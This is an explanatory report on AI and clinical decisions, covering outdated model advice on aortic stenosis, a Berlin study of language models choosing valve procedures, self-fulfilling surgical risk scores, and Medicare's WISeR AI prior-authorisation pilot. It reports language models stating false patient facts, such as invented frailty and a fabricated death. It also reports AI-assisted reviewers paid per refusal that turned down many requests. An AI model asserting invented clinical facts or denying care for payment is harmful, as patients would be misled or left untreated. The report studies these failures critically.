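The European guideline changed in 2025. Doctors should now consider early intervention as an alternative to watchful waiting if the patient has severe stenosis without symptoms, a low procedural risk and an ejection fraction of at least 50%. This is a class IIa recommendation, which means the evidence favours the treatment but is not strong enough for a firm instruction. EMJ's *ESC Congress Update on ESCEACTS 2025 Valvular Heart Disease Guidelines* (2025) describes the randomised data as "scarce and conflicting".

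Specialists disagree about how far the advice should change. Cook, Pibarot and colleagues (2026), who include the EARLY TAVR leader Philippe Généreux, call the change pivotal and advocate a proactive approach with early referral. The American cardiologist Robert Bonow told TCTMD that doctors should lean towards early intervention in very severe cases, but that waiting remains reasonable for patients who accept close follow-up and will report symptoms promptly. The American guideline already supported considering prompt replacement when the peak speed exceeds 5 metres per second. American regulators have gone further by approving one manufacturer's catheter valve for severe stenosis without symptoms, according to Medical Device Network. A larger trial, EASY-AS, is under way.

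*TAVR in Patients with Moderate Aortic Stenosis with At-Risk Features* (Généreux, Makkar and colleagues, November 2026) reported PROGRESS, a later trial of 744 people with only moderate stenosis but a symptom or another sign of higher risk. After two years, 16.7% of those given TAVR had died or had a heart-failure event, compared with 23.9% under surveillance. The benefit again came from fewer heart-failure events (10.8% against 19.0%), not fewer deaths (8.4% against 7.3%). The valves' manufacturer paid for the trial. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Aortenstenose* (2026) points out that guidelines have so far recommended TAVR only for severe stenosis.

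### Advice that used to be right

Most of the literature on severe stenosis without symptoms recommends waiting, so a language model's training data will contain the old rule far more often than the new one. If the data end before November 2026, they will not include PROGRESS at all. Web search helps only if the model checks dates. For example, HMP Global Learning Network describes a European position from the 2021 guideline as "current". That may have been true at the time, but a model that finds the page today could still repeat it.

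Training a model on past decisions has the same weakness. In hospital records from before 2025, specialists will have told most patients without symptoms to wait, so the model will learn that waiting is correct. Testing it on other records from the same years would not reveal the problem, because the model would agree with the doctors and score well. It could also learn to undertreat elderly people. Duk-Hyun Kang, who led RECOVERY, told TCTMD that doctors substantially undertreat severe stenosis in this group.

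Such a model can become outdated even if the disease does not change. TAVR has made valve replacement less burdensome for many older patients, which lowers the threshold for intervening. A model still based on the burden of open surgery will advise waiting too often.

A model that learns the new rule without its conditions would make the opposite error, recommending treatment too readily. In its announcement of the 2025 guideline, the European Society of Cardiology says early treatment is encouraged "for all patients" with severe high-gradient stenosis and no symptoms. That sentence omits the conditions on procedural risk and ejection fraction. A model that learned only from the announcement might recommend a new valve to a frail patient whom the guideline does not cover.

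These are inferences from how developers build models. The studies of language models in heart-valve disease have tested other weaknesses.

### Eighty patients in Berlin

*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on the records of 80 patients with severe stenosis at the Charité hospital in Berlin. In 2022 the hospital's multidisciplinary team had chosen TAVR for 56 of them and surgery for 24. The researchers asked each model to choose between the two procedures, and repeated each question ten times.

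The models first received the original long, unstructured hospital letters and test reports. Their agreement with the team was poor (kappa −0.47 to 0.22). Adding a summary of the 2021 European guideline raised DeepSeek-R1's kappa to 0.40 but hardly helped the other models. Replacing the reports with short summaries written by doctors helped much more, and the best kappa with both the case summary and the guideline was 0.63. Even then, the best models only matched a simple flowchart based on the guideline.

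With the original reports, every model except BioGPT, a small medical model, chose TAVR considerably more often than the team did. Roeschl and colleagues suggest this may be because the internet contains more about TAVR than about surgery. The results show a bias towards the less invasive procedure, but they can't show one towards waiting, because the researchers excluded conservative management as an answer. Hardly any patients who reach this hospital's team are candidates for it. Roeschl and colleagues cite a study by Salihu and colleagues that did include conservative management. GPT-4 agreed substantially with specialists in that study, but it had received 14 selected facts about each patient instead of the full records.

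All the models stated things that were false or absent from the records. PaLM 2 recommended TAVR for a 56-year-old man because of severe frailty and previous heart surgery, neither of which he had. BioGPT recommended a heart transplant for a 75-year-old woman and added that she had died. Patients would find such errors harder to spot than doctors would, and are more likely to paste in a whole hospital letter than a careful summary. Newer models may cope better with long records.

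The study also shows how quickly a correct answer can become outdated. GPT-3.5 recommended surgery for a healthy 72-year-old woman once and TAVR another time. The researchers marked TAVR as wrong, in line with the team's choice and the 2021 guideline, which generally favoured surgery for low-risk patients under 75. The 2025 guideline lowered that age limit to 70, so TAVR might now be the better answer for her. Before using the Berlin cases to test a new model, a hospital would have to reassess which answers are correct.

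### Surgeons marking the answers

In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 15 complex scenarios written by senior heart surgeons. A separate group of surgeons rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score ranged from 0.521 for a medical version of Llama 3 to 0.896 for OpenAI's o1. The models scored well on understanding the scenarios (0.920) but badly on patient safety (0.507) and avoiding hallucinations (0.549). A poor safety score could reflect advice that leads to a needless operation or a dangerous delay, so these results do not show whether the models favour operating or waiting.

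The surgeons then saw reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. Leon and colleagues conclude that experts often accept flawed answers at first reading. Some surgeons may have deferred to their colleagues' reference answers, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a specialist to catch an outdated recommendation, especially one that matches the specialist's training.

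### Deciding when to replace the valve

A model that advises on when to replace a valve should name the guideline and year behind each recommendation, so that a doctor can see that "wait for symptoms" comes from 2021. Roeschl and colleagues suggest using language models to extract facts from the records and leaving the decision to a simpler, predictable program. This would also make the advice easier to update, because a hospital can change an age limit in a flowchart and check the result, but it cannot easily tell whether a language model has stopped using the old limit. Their experiment suggests that adding the new guideline to the prompt is not enough if the patient's details are still hard to find in long reports.

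Staying up to date also requires reading past the headline. The American College of Cardiology's *PROGRESS* (2026) has the word "superior" in its title, but the trial found no reduction in deaths. A model that relied on the title alone might recommend valve replacement for moderate stenosis.

The model also needs measurements from several dates. Suppose two patients feel well and both have a peak speed of 4.6 metres per second. A year ago, the first patient's was 4.5 and the second's was 4.0. In RECOVERY, a rise of more than 0.5 in a year was a reason to refer a patient for a new valve, as were symptoms or an ejection fraction below 50%. Only the second patient has crossed that limit, but a model given only the latest scan would give both the same advice. Identifying who benefits from early treatment is harder than identifying who is getting worse. *Cardiac Biomarkers in Patients With Asymptomatic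 Severe Aortic Stenosis* describes how the EARLY TAVR researchers collected blood samples to investigate who benefits.

Advice to wait should come with the date of the next check. Patients in RECOVERY had an echocardiogram every year and saw a doctor after three, six and twelve months, then every six months. Annual visits would be too few, because almost a quarter of the surveillance group in EARLY TAVR received a new valve within six months. Since patients can take months to report symptoms, someone should ask them about breathlessness at set times and repeat the exercise test if the answer is unclear.

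New evidence is another reason to review advice to wait. A patient whose doctors advised waiting in the spring of 2025 may have needed to discuss the decision again that autumn, even if the valve was stable, because the guideline had changed. Software could help by searching a hospital's records for people who were told to wait under the old guideline.

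## Emergency surgery: when a prediction of death becomes a reason not to operate

Patients can usually postpone a heart valve replacement, but someone with a hole in the bowel has only hours or days. The bowel's contents leak into the abdomen and cause an infection that usually kills without treatment. The standard treatment is an emergency laparotomy, in which a surgeon opens the abdomen and repairs or removes the damaged bowel. Many of these patients are old and already ill, and surgeons sometimes conclude that an operation would only add to their suffering. Surgeons often have a computed risk of death in front of them when they make this decision.

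### Three calculators

The best-known calculator comes from the American College of Surgeons (ACS). According to *New Horizons of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Surgery*, it dates from 2013 and draws on data from about 1.5 million patients at 393 hospitals. A doctor enters the planned operation and some patient details, and the calculator estimates the chances of death and various complications.

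POTTER, a phone app for emergency operations, uses decision trees. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains that each answer determines the next question, so a blood result can matter a lot for one patient and not come up for another. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues trained POTTER on about 383,000 emergency operations from the American College of Surgeons' database.

MySurgeryRisk, from the University of Florida, reads the hospital's electronic records, so nobody has to type anything in. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that uses 99 facts about each patient. The study's data cover 508,097 hospital stays with major surgery at 14 Florida institutions.

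All three rank patients well. *POTTER Risk Calculator Is Accurate and User-Friendly for EGS Laparotomy Patients* (American College of Surgeons [ACS], 2024) reports that POTTER had an AUC of 0.90 for death among 361 emergency laparotomy patients at two hospitals. The predicted percentages are less reliable. *Prospective multicenter external validation of postoperative mortality prediction tools* (Kokkinakis, Kritsotakis and Paterakis, 2023) tested four calculators, including POTTER and the ACS's, on 631 patients at 11 Greek hospitals. The AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but predicted risks matched the observed deaths well only when surgeons adjusted ACS predictions that were relatively low.

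MySurgeryRisk had an AUC of 0.95 for predicting death in hospital, though Ren and colleagues tested it on later patients from the same 14 institutions, which is an easier test than using patients from other institutions. Only 0.8% of the patients died. At the study's cut-off, the model flagged 91% of those who died, but about 96% of the patients it flagged survived their hospital stay. It also overestimated the risk of death when its prediction was above 50%, and it was less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals or with severely disturbed body chemistry. A model can therefore have a high AUC across all surgical patients but predict poorly for the few whose doctors are considering whether surgery is futile.

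*Augmenting decision making in acute care surgery* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies of machine-learning models for trauma, emergency surgery and surgical intensive care. Only five tested the model on outside data, and none predicted an outcome that patients had reported themselves. Patient-reported outcomes matter here because an 85-year-old may care more about living at home again than about being alive after 30 days.

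### Surgeons with and without a score

Surgeons also tend to overestimate the risk of death. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' predictions. Six allowed a comparison of predicted and actual deaths soon after surgery, and in five, surgeons predicted 1.5 to 2.2 times as many deaths as occurred. Scoring tools generally did better, and combining a tool with the surgeon's judgement did best.

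In *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023), 30 surgeons predicted the outcomes of 150 real emergency patients, and a randomly chosen half of the surgeons used the POTTER app. The AUC for predicting death was 0.841 for surgeons without the app, 0.870 for those with it and 0.880 for the app alone. But surgeons with the app were worse at predicting septic shock, a dangerous collapse in blood pressure caused by infection, with an AUC of 0.712 against 0.820 for those without it.

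Better predictions may not change what surgeons do. *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* reports a randomised experiment with 779 American surgeons. All read four invented cases in which the best treatment was uncertain, and about half also saw the ACS calculator's results. Every surgeon then estimated the chance of death or a serious complication from surgery.

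| Case | Calculator | Surgeons who had not seen it | Surgeons who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel losing its blood supply | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Blocked small bowel | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% |

Surgeons who saw the calculator's figures gave lower estimates in every case than those who did not, but the average willingness to recommend an operation was 3.7 out of 5 in both groups. *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making* describes a similar result in an experiment on cancer surgery.

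Surgeons can have good reason to recommend an operation despite a high risk score. A surgeon who believes that a patient with a dying bowel has almost no chance without an operation should recommend one whether the risk of surgery is 25% or 65%. In practice, however, high scores seem to count against surgery. A British audit of patients refused an emergency laparotomy found that doctors gave a high risk score as one of their reasons in about half of cases.

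### What the score leaves out

A calculator's output is the risk of death if the patient has surgery. To decide, the surgeon also needs the risk without it, because the treatment effect is the difference between the two. These three invented patients show how much the second number matters:

| Patient | Risk of death with surgery | Risk of death without surgery | Lives saved by operating on 100 such patients |
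|---|---|---|---|
| Active 70-year-old with a hole in the bowel | 40% | 95% | 55 |
| Healthy 50-year-old with an inflamed gallbladder | 5% | 6% | 1 |
| Very frail 88-year-old with a partly blocked bowel | 40% | 35% | −5 |

The first patient has eight times the surgical risk of the second but gains far more from an operation. The first and third have the same risk score but should probably get opposite advice. A hospital that refused surgery to everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would correctly turn away the third patient, but it would also turn away the first, which would be a disastrous mistake.

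A more accurate calculator would not fix this, because developers train these tools, like the knee-replacement model, only on people who had operations. The most important input in MySurgeryRisk is the type of operation, which presupposes that there will be one.

Britain's National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (2026) provides rare data on 943 patients at 91 hospitals whose doctors suspected a perforated bowel or too little blood flow to the bowel and decided not to operate. Their median predicted risk of death with surgery was 41%. Without surgery, 80.2% died within 30 days and 86.7% within 90 days.

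Surgery would probably have saved fewer of these patients than the difference between the two figures (about 39 in every 100), because the audit's risk score is based on patients whom surgeons considered fit enough for an operation. Those they turned down were probably sicker in ways the score does not include, such as having advanced cancer, so their real risk of dying with surgery was probably higher than 41%. If it was 60%, surgery would still have saved 20 in every 100, and if it was 80%, almost none.

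The audit does show that a 41% risk is not, by itself, a reason to refuse to operate. A quarter of these patients had a predicted risk of 24% or less, which is unlikely to have been a good reason not to operate. Their doctors may have had excellent other reasons, and one in ten of all the patients declined surgery themselves.

The audit also found that patients who did not have an operation died at similar rates at every level of frailty. Without surgery, a perforated bowel seems to be about as deadly for fit people as for frail people. Frailty matters mainly because it makes surgery riskier.

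### How a prediction makes itself true

A prediction of death can lead doctors to withhold treatment, which can cause the patient to die and make the prediction seem correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that the usual accuracy checks can miss this. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest.

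Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from patients it would help while still giving it to patients it doesn't help.

Invented numbers for 200 patients show what happens to the model's accuracy:

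| | Alive after six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumours | Alive after six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Using the model has caused 20 additional deaths, and its AUC has risen. The gap between the two groups has widened only because one group now does worse.

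Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in other cases too. If a treatment helps everyone to some extent, and a hospital switches from treating all patients to treating only those with a good predicted outcome, the AUC will stay the same or rise even though the untreated patients do worse. The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, but nothing suggests that the same problem can't occur there.

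A calibration check would show that the model in the example predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, when only 20% survive. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 20% and pass the check, but its prediction would make the case for withholding treatment look even stronger.

A high predicted risk can also lead doctors to give extra care, so that fewer of those patients die and the model appears less accurate. Ren and colleagues suggest that this might be why MySurgeryRisk predicted too many deaths among the patients it rated as highest risk. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone might withdraw it while it was helping patients.

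*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a further danger. In its hypothetical example, a hospital refuses to put patients on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body if their predicted chance of survival is under 10%. The machine may later improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because none of them would receive it.

### Brain haemorrhage and asthma

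The clearest clinical example comes from doctors' own predictions. After a large bleed into the brain, doctors often expect death or severe disability, and they may advise the family within a day to limit or stop treatment. Most of these patients then die. Kyra Becker and colleagues warned in 2001 that such predictions could be self-fulfilling, after finding that the level of medical support was the strongest predictor of who died. Prognostic scores built from such patients include the effect of stopping treatment but attribute it to the bleed.

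In a study published in 2015, Lewis Morgenstern and colleagues tested what happens if doctors wait before limiting treatment. They gave 109 patients with serious bleeds full treatment for at least five days, with no orders to withhold resuscitation. A standard score implied that about half would die within 30 days, but only about 20% did. The study had no control group and left out patients whose families had already asked to limit treatment, so the comparison probably makes full treatment look more effective than it is. Many of the survivors had severe disabilities. American guidelines now advise doctors to postpone new limits on treatment until at least the second full day in hospital, unless the patient had asked for them beforehand.

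Some patients whose doctors stop treatment early would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that these cases also prevent learning. The records contain a prediction of death followed by a death, whether or not treatment would have made a difference.

Past treatment can also make dangerous conditions look safe. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, partly to decide which patients could safely stay at home. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because doctors knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. If doctors had followed the model and sent them home, more of them would have died.

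Researchers had first noticed the asthma pattern in the 1990s, in a set of readable rules. They then decided not to use a more accurate neural network trained on the same data, because they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana's team built a model that shows how much each factor contributes, so a doctor can spot an absurd one and remove it. This helps with obvious errors like the asthma pattern, but it would not have helped with the radiotherapy example, where the link between fast growth and early death looks sensible.

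### Estimating the effect of surgery from past records

For many emergencies, no randomised trial has measured the risk without surgery. In *Effectiveness of emergency surgery for five common acute conditions* (2022), Hutchings, O'Neill and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of surgery from the records of almost 900,000 emergency admissions to English hospitals.

Simply comparing patients who had surgery with those who did not would be misleading. Among people with diverticular disease, which can inflame or perforate the bowel, those who had emergency surgery spent 19 fewer of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital than those who did not. That could be because surgeons operate on the worst cases.

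The researchers therefore used differences in how readily hospitals operate. Two similar patients may get different treatment because they live in different towns, almost as if treatment were assigned at random. For each patient, the researchers calculated what share of similar emergencies the hospital had operated on in the previous 12 months. They then estimated the effect of surgery from how outcomes varied with that share. The 19-day difference for diverticular disease shrank to less than three days under this method and was no longer statistically significant.

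The table gives the estimated effect of emergency surgery on days alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days. A positive number means that surgery is estimated to increase those days.

| Condition | All patients | Patients without frailty | Patients with severe frailty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | −0.7 | −0.2 | −21.0 |
| Gallstone disease | 0.6 | 0.9 | −5.7 |
| Diverticular disease | −2.7 | 5.4 | −38.9 |
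| Hernia | −0.1 | 2.3 | −19.5 |
| Blocked bowel | 3.3 | 18.2 | −34.5 |

On average, surgery made little difference for any of the conditions. But fit patients with a blocked bowel gained 18 days from surgery, while severely frail patients lost 34.

The method works only if a hospital's readiness to operate affects patients' outcomes solely by changing whether they have surgery. If hospitals that operate more also have better intensive care, surgery will look better than it is. Hutchings and colleagues adjusted for measures of hospital quality and found that patients' recorded characteristics were similar across hospitals, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the assumption holds. Some of the detailed results are also hard to reconcile. Surgery for a blocked bowel appeared to add 26 days for people with three or more other serious illnesses, although many of them must also have been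 frail. The estimates for severe frailty are a good reason to hesitate before operating, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

The study's results also do not apply to every emergency. "Not operating" included antibiotics, draining an abscess through the skin and later surgery. A patient with a large hole in the bowel may have none of these alternatives.

### When surgery is futile

Surgery can be withheld too readily, but not every operation is worthwhile. Alvin Kwok and colleagues reported in 2011 that, of the older Americans on Medicare who died in 2008, 32% had an operation in hospital in their last year of life, 18% in their last month and 8% in their last week. The study included only people who died, leaving out everyone the same operations saved, so it does not show that the operations were useless. Still, an operation in the last week of life has usually failed, and the patient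 may have spent that week on a ventilator instead of with family.

Survival without surgery can be hard too. *Characterisation of older patients that require, but do not undergo, emergency laparotomy* followed 750 British patients with a median age of 83. About a fifth were alive after 90 days, and 77% of these survivors had gone home needing more care than before. A doctor who advises against surgery should not say that death is certain without it, or promise a return to normal life.

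Some hospitals now screen patients for frailty before planned operations. Daniel Hall and colleagues (2017) studied a programme at a veterans' hospital in Nebraska, where a senior surgeon reviewed every frail patient's case and could involve other specialists or change the plan. The share of frail patients who died within 30 days of surgery fell from 12.2% to 3.8%.

The programme probably explains only part of the fall in deaths. The death rate also fell, from 1.2% to 0.3%, among patients who were not frail, whom the review did not target. The share of patients counted as frail rose from 4% to 11%, which suggests that the later group included milder cases. The figures also cover only people who had surgery. If the review led surgeons to turn away the sickest patients, deaths after surgery would fall even if everyone turned away died.

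There is less evidence on the conversation itself. Margaret Schwarze and colleagues (2020) sent older patients a list of questions to ask the surgeon before a major operation. In a randomised trial with 446 patients, the list had no clear effect on how actively patients took part in the decision. Pausing to ask what the patient hopes for still seems sensible, because no calculator can determine this, but nobody has shown that it improves outcomes in emergencies.

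There is often less time for a pause in an emergency, though usually enough for a short one. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *First National NoLap Report launched today* (2026), neither the patient nor a relative took part in one in five decisions not to operate. The audit also found that a single specialty, nearly always general surgery, made about 43% of the decisions alone. Some of these patients will have been unconscious with no family to call. In the other cases, the doctors decided that surgery was not worth the burden without asking the person who would have borne it. (Cost, a separate ground for refusing an operation, played no part in the reasons the audit lists.)

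### Following the patients who had no operation

A hospital that wants to know whether a risk score helps should test what happens when doctors use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model, then comparing outcomes for all patients of doctors with and without access. The comparison would include deaths among people refused surgery as well as among those who had it. They also want developers to use large trials, or methods like the English study's, to predict a patient's outcome under each treatment rather than a single outcome under whatever doctors did in the past.

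A trial that withheld surgery from otherwise healthy patients with a perforated bowel would be unethical, but surgeons already disagree enough about operating on severely frail patients that a trial might be possible. Hutchings and colleagues suggest one for emergency hernias, where many patients have surgery and many do not.

Until such trials exist, hospitals can at least keep track of the patients they do not operate on. This is difficult because a decision not to operate leaves no entry in the operating theatre's records. Only about half of the hospitals that send data on operations to the British audit also reported patients who had none. Doctors had recorded a formal risk assessment for 72% of those patients. Without the predicted risk, the reason for the decision and the outcome, a hospital cannot tell whether its refusals are based on the score or on the patient's interests.

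Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the FDA and its European counterpart plan to monitor medical AI after release mainly by its predictive accuracy, which can improve while patients do worse. The most informative cases may be patients whose doctors operated despite a very high predicted risk of death. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests using such cases to check a model's forecasts, and giving less weight to deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment. A hospital that always follows its model's predictions will have no such cases.

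## Medicare's WISeR programme: AI that recommends against payment

Surgeons use risk scores to decide whether to operate, while insurers use software to decide whether to pay for a procedure that a doctor has already recommended. Under prior authorisation, the doctor asks the insurer to approve payment before going ahead. If the insurer refuses, the patient usually has to pay, wait or go without.

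Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The government pays doctors and hospitals directly in traditional Medicare, and pays private insurers to provide cover in Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) notes that Advantage insurers routinely require prior authorisation, whereas traditional Medicare has rarely done so.

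In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews requests with the help of AI and earns a share of what Medicare saves from refused requests.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) lists the procedures planned for the first year. CMS looked for treatments that are not urgent, already have published coverage rules, and cost enough to be worth checking. They include:

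| Procedure | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis | Washing out or trimming a worn knee through small cuts |
| Vertebral augmentation | Injecting cement into a collapsed bone in the spine |
| Cervical fusion | Joining bones in the neck |
| Epidural steroid injections | Injecting an anti-inflammatory drug near the spinal nerves |
| Nerve stimulators | Implanting a device that stimulates nerves, for example to treat pain or incontinence |
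| Skin substitutes | Covering a chronic wound with manufactured or donated tissue |

### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the route a request takes:

1. The doctor's office sends the request and the patient's records to the company, either directly or through Medicare's usual claims contractor.
2. The company checks the records against Medicare's coverage rules. Software can approve the request without a person looking at it, and the approval lasts 120 days.
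3. Before the company refuses, a clinician must review the request. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.
5. The doctor can also do the procedure anyway and bill for it. Medicare will then deny the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

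Doctors may skip the request. The company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, so the doctor finds out only after the procedure whether they will be paid.

The appeal comes too late for many patients. They can appeal only against a denied bill, so a clinician must first warn them that Medicare will probably not pay and then do the procedure. A patient who can't take that financial risk goes without the procedure and has no bill to appeal against.

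### What a refusal is worth

For each refusal that stands, the company receives

payment = 25% × average cost × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier.

The average cost is what Medicare has recently paid in that area when patients had the procedure. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors were denying as medically unnecessary before WISeR. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are.

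Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $10,000 and the contractors used to deny 3% of claims. A company with a top quality score earns $2,425 for refusing the procedure, one with the worst score earns about $2,183, and neither earns anything for approving it.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against wrongful refusals. CMS audits decisions, pays the company only once however often the doctor resubmits, and takes the money back after a successful appeal. The company also bears the cost of every review. If reviewing and defending a refusal costs it $200, refusing the $10,000 procedure is profitable only when the refusal has more than about an 8% chance of standing. Refusing a $300 injection would earn it about $73, so it would lose money. The financial incentive to refuse is therefore greatest for expensive procedures, which may not be the most harmful.

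The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent. A company with 1,000 lasting refusals and the top score would earn slightly less than one with 1,112 and the worst score. CMS can also withhold all payment from a company or remove it from the programme, which is a much stronger deterrent if companies believe CMS would do it.

The company loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets approval. Under the guide, a new request made after 120 days counts as a separate case, so the company apparently keeps the payment even if it then approves the same procedure for the same patient.

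Medicare's coverage rules, not the company, formally set the threshold for paying, and WISeR leaves them unchanged. But the reviewer still has to decide how much proof is enough. For example, a rule may require that a patient has tried physiotherapy, and the notes may mention it only in passing. By the threshold formula, the amount of proof required should depend on how much a needless procedure harms patients compared with a needless refusal. The company's payment depends on neither harm, which gives it a reason to demand more proof than patients would want.

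### Doctors earn by operating

The doctor and hospital have the opposite incentive. In the same example, they receive $10,000 if the procedure goes ahead and nothing if the patient has physiotherapy elsewhere. Much of that money pays for staff and equipment, so their profit may not be much larger than the company's $2,425. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026), Yaver, a critic of WISeR, acknowledges the argument that paying per procedure can encourage doctors to order treatment patients don't need.

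Doctors do have other reasons for restraint. Unlike the company's reviewer, who has only the records, they have examined the patient, owe them a legal duty of care, and have to face them if the procedure goes wrong.

Setting one incentive against the other does not guarantee a good decision, because the programme can end up rewarding good paperwork. A doctor who does many needless procedures has good reason to learn what a successful request must contain, while a careful doctor who keeps poor notes may have requests refused.

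### A difficult first year

The launch went badly. About a month beforehand, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. In Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Newsweek describes the letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

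| State | Company | Problem raised by CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal, due on 5 January, still not working a month later |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and a questionable pattern of refusals |
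| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter released |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter released |

Genzeon said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed timetable and said the technical problems had not affected its clinical reviews.

Patients' experience seems to have varied greatly between states. Cohere's chief medical officer said that most approved requests in Texas got an answer the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. In Washington, the University of Washington's hospitals reported waiting 15 to 20 days for decisions that used to take one day for urgent cases and three for others, according to a report by the Office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the programme. In a survey by the state's hospital association, included in the same report, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures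 that patients used to have within about two weeks.

Refusal rates varied too. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites early figures from Texas, where the company there approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. Two of the WISeR companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. EFF found that Virtix, in Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

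A lower approval rate than in Medicare Advantage is not necessarily a fault, because CMS chose procedures it suspected doctors of overusing. PYMNTS reported that Abe Sutton, the head of CMS's innovation centre, expected some variation from Medicare Advantage at the outset, and that Cohere's chief medical officer expected approval rates to rise as doctors learned what to submit. But these explanations apply to both Texas and Washington, so they can't easily account for the gap between the two.

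There do not yet seem to be public figures on how many WISeR refusals patients or doctors have overturned on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, a separate KFF analysis found that people appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so it does not follow that most of the other refusals were wrong. Still, a low number of appeals under WISeR would not show that its refusals were right.

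Since April, CMS has allowed companies to approve part of a request instead of refusing all of it. In July, under another CMS change, the companies began exempting doctors who had made at least ten requests and had 90% or more approved. This should spare careful doctors paperwork, although few will qualify in a state where the company refuses most requests.

Congress has not stopped the programme. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR for congressional review before it took effect. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes a June letter asking CMS for more information. A Republican-led House committee voted that month to cut off the funding, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary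 law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop the programme.

### Fewer procedures

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent study of WISeR's effects in October 2026. They compared the six WISeR states with other states over the programme's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to the other states, and the other covered procedures by about 20%. Procedures outside the programme did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused the declines.

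The data included patients with other insurance, so the fall among people in traditional Medicare could be larger. But some procedures may only have been postponed. If every patient had waited two to six weeks longer than before, as in the Washington survey, the six-month count would have fallen by 8% to 23% even if everyone eventually had the procedure. Waits were probably shorter in Texas, so postponement is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If postponement explains much of the fall, the numbers should partly recover later.

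The study also can't show whether patients needed the procedures they missed, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. A 20% fall could mean patients avoided a lot of overtreatment, or that many went without procedures that would have helped them.

### The case for checking

CMS has a good argument that somebody should check these procedures. Medicare's advisers estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. That estimate includes many services outside WISeR, so the case for checking each procedure on the list needs other evidence.

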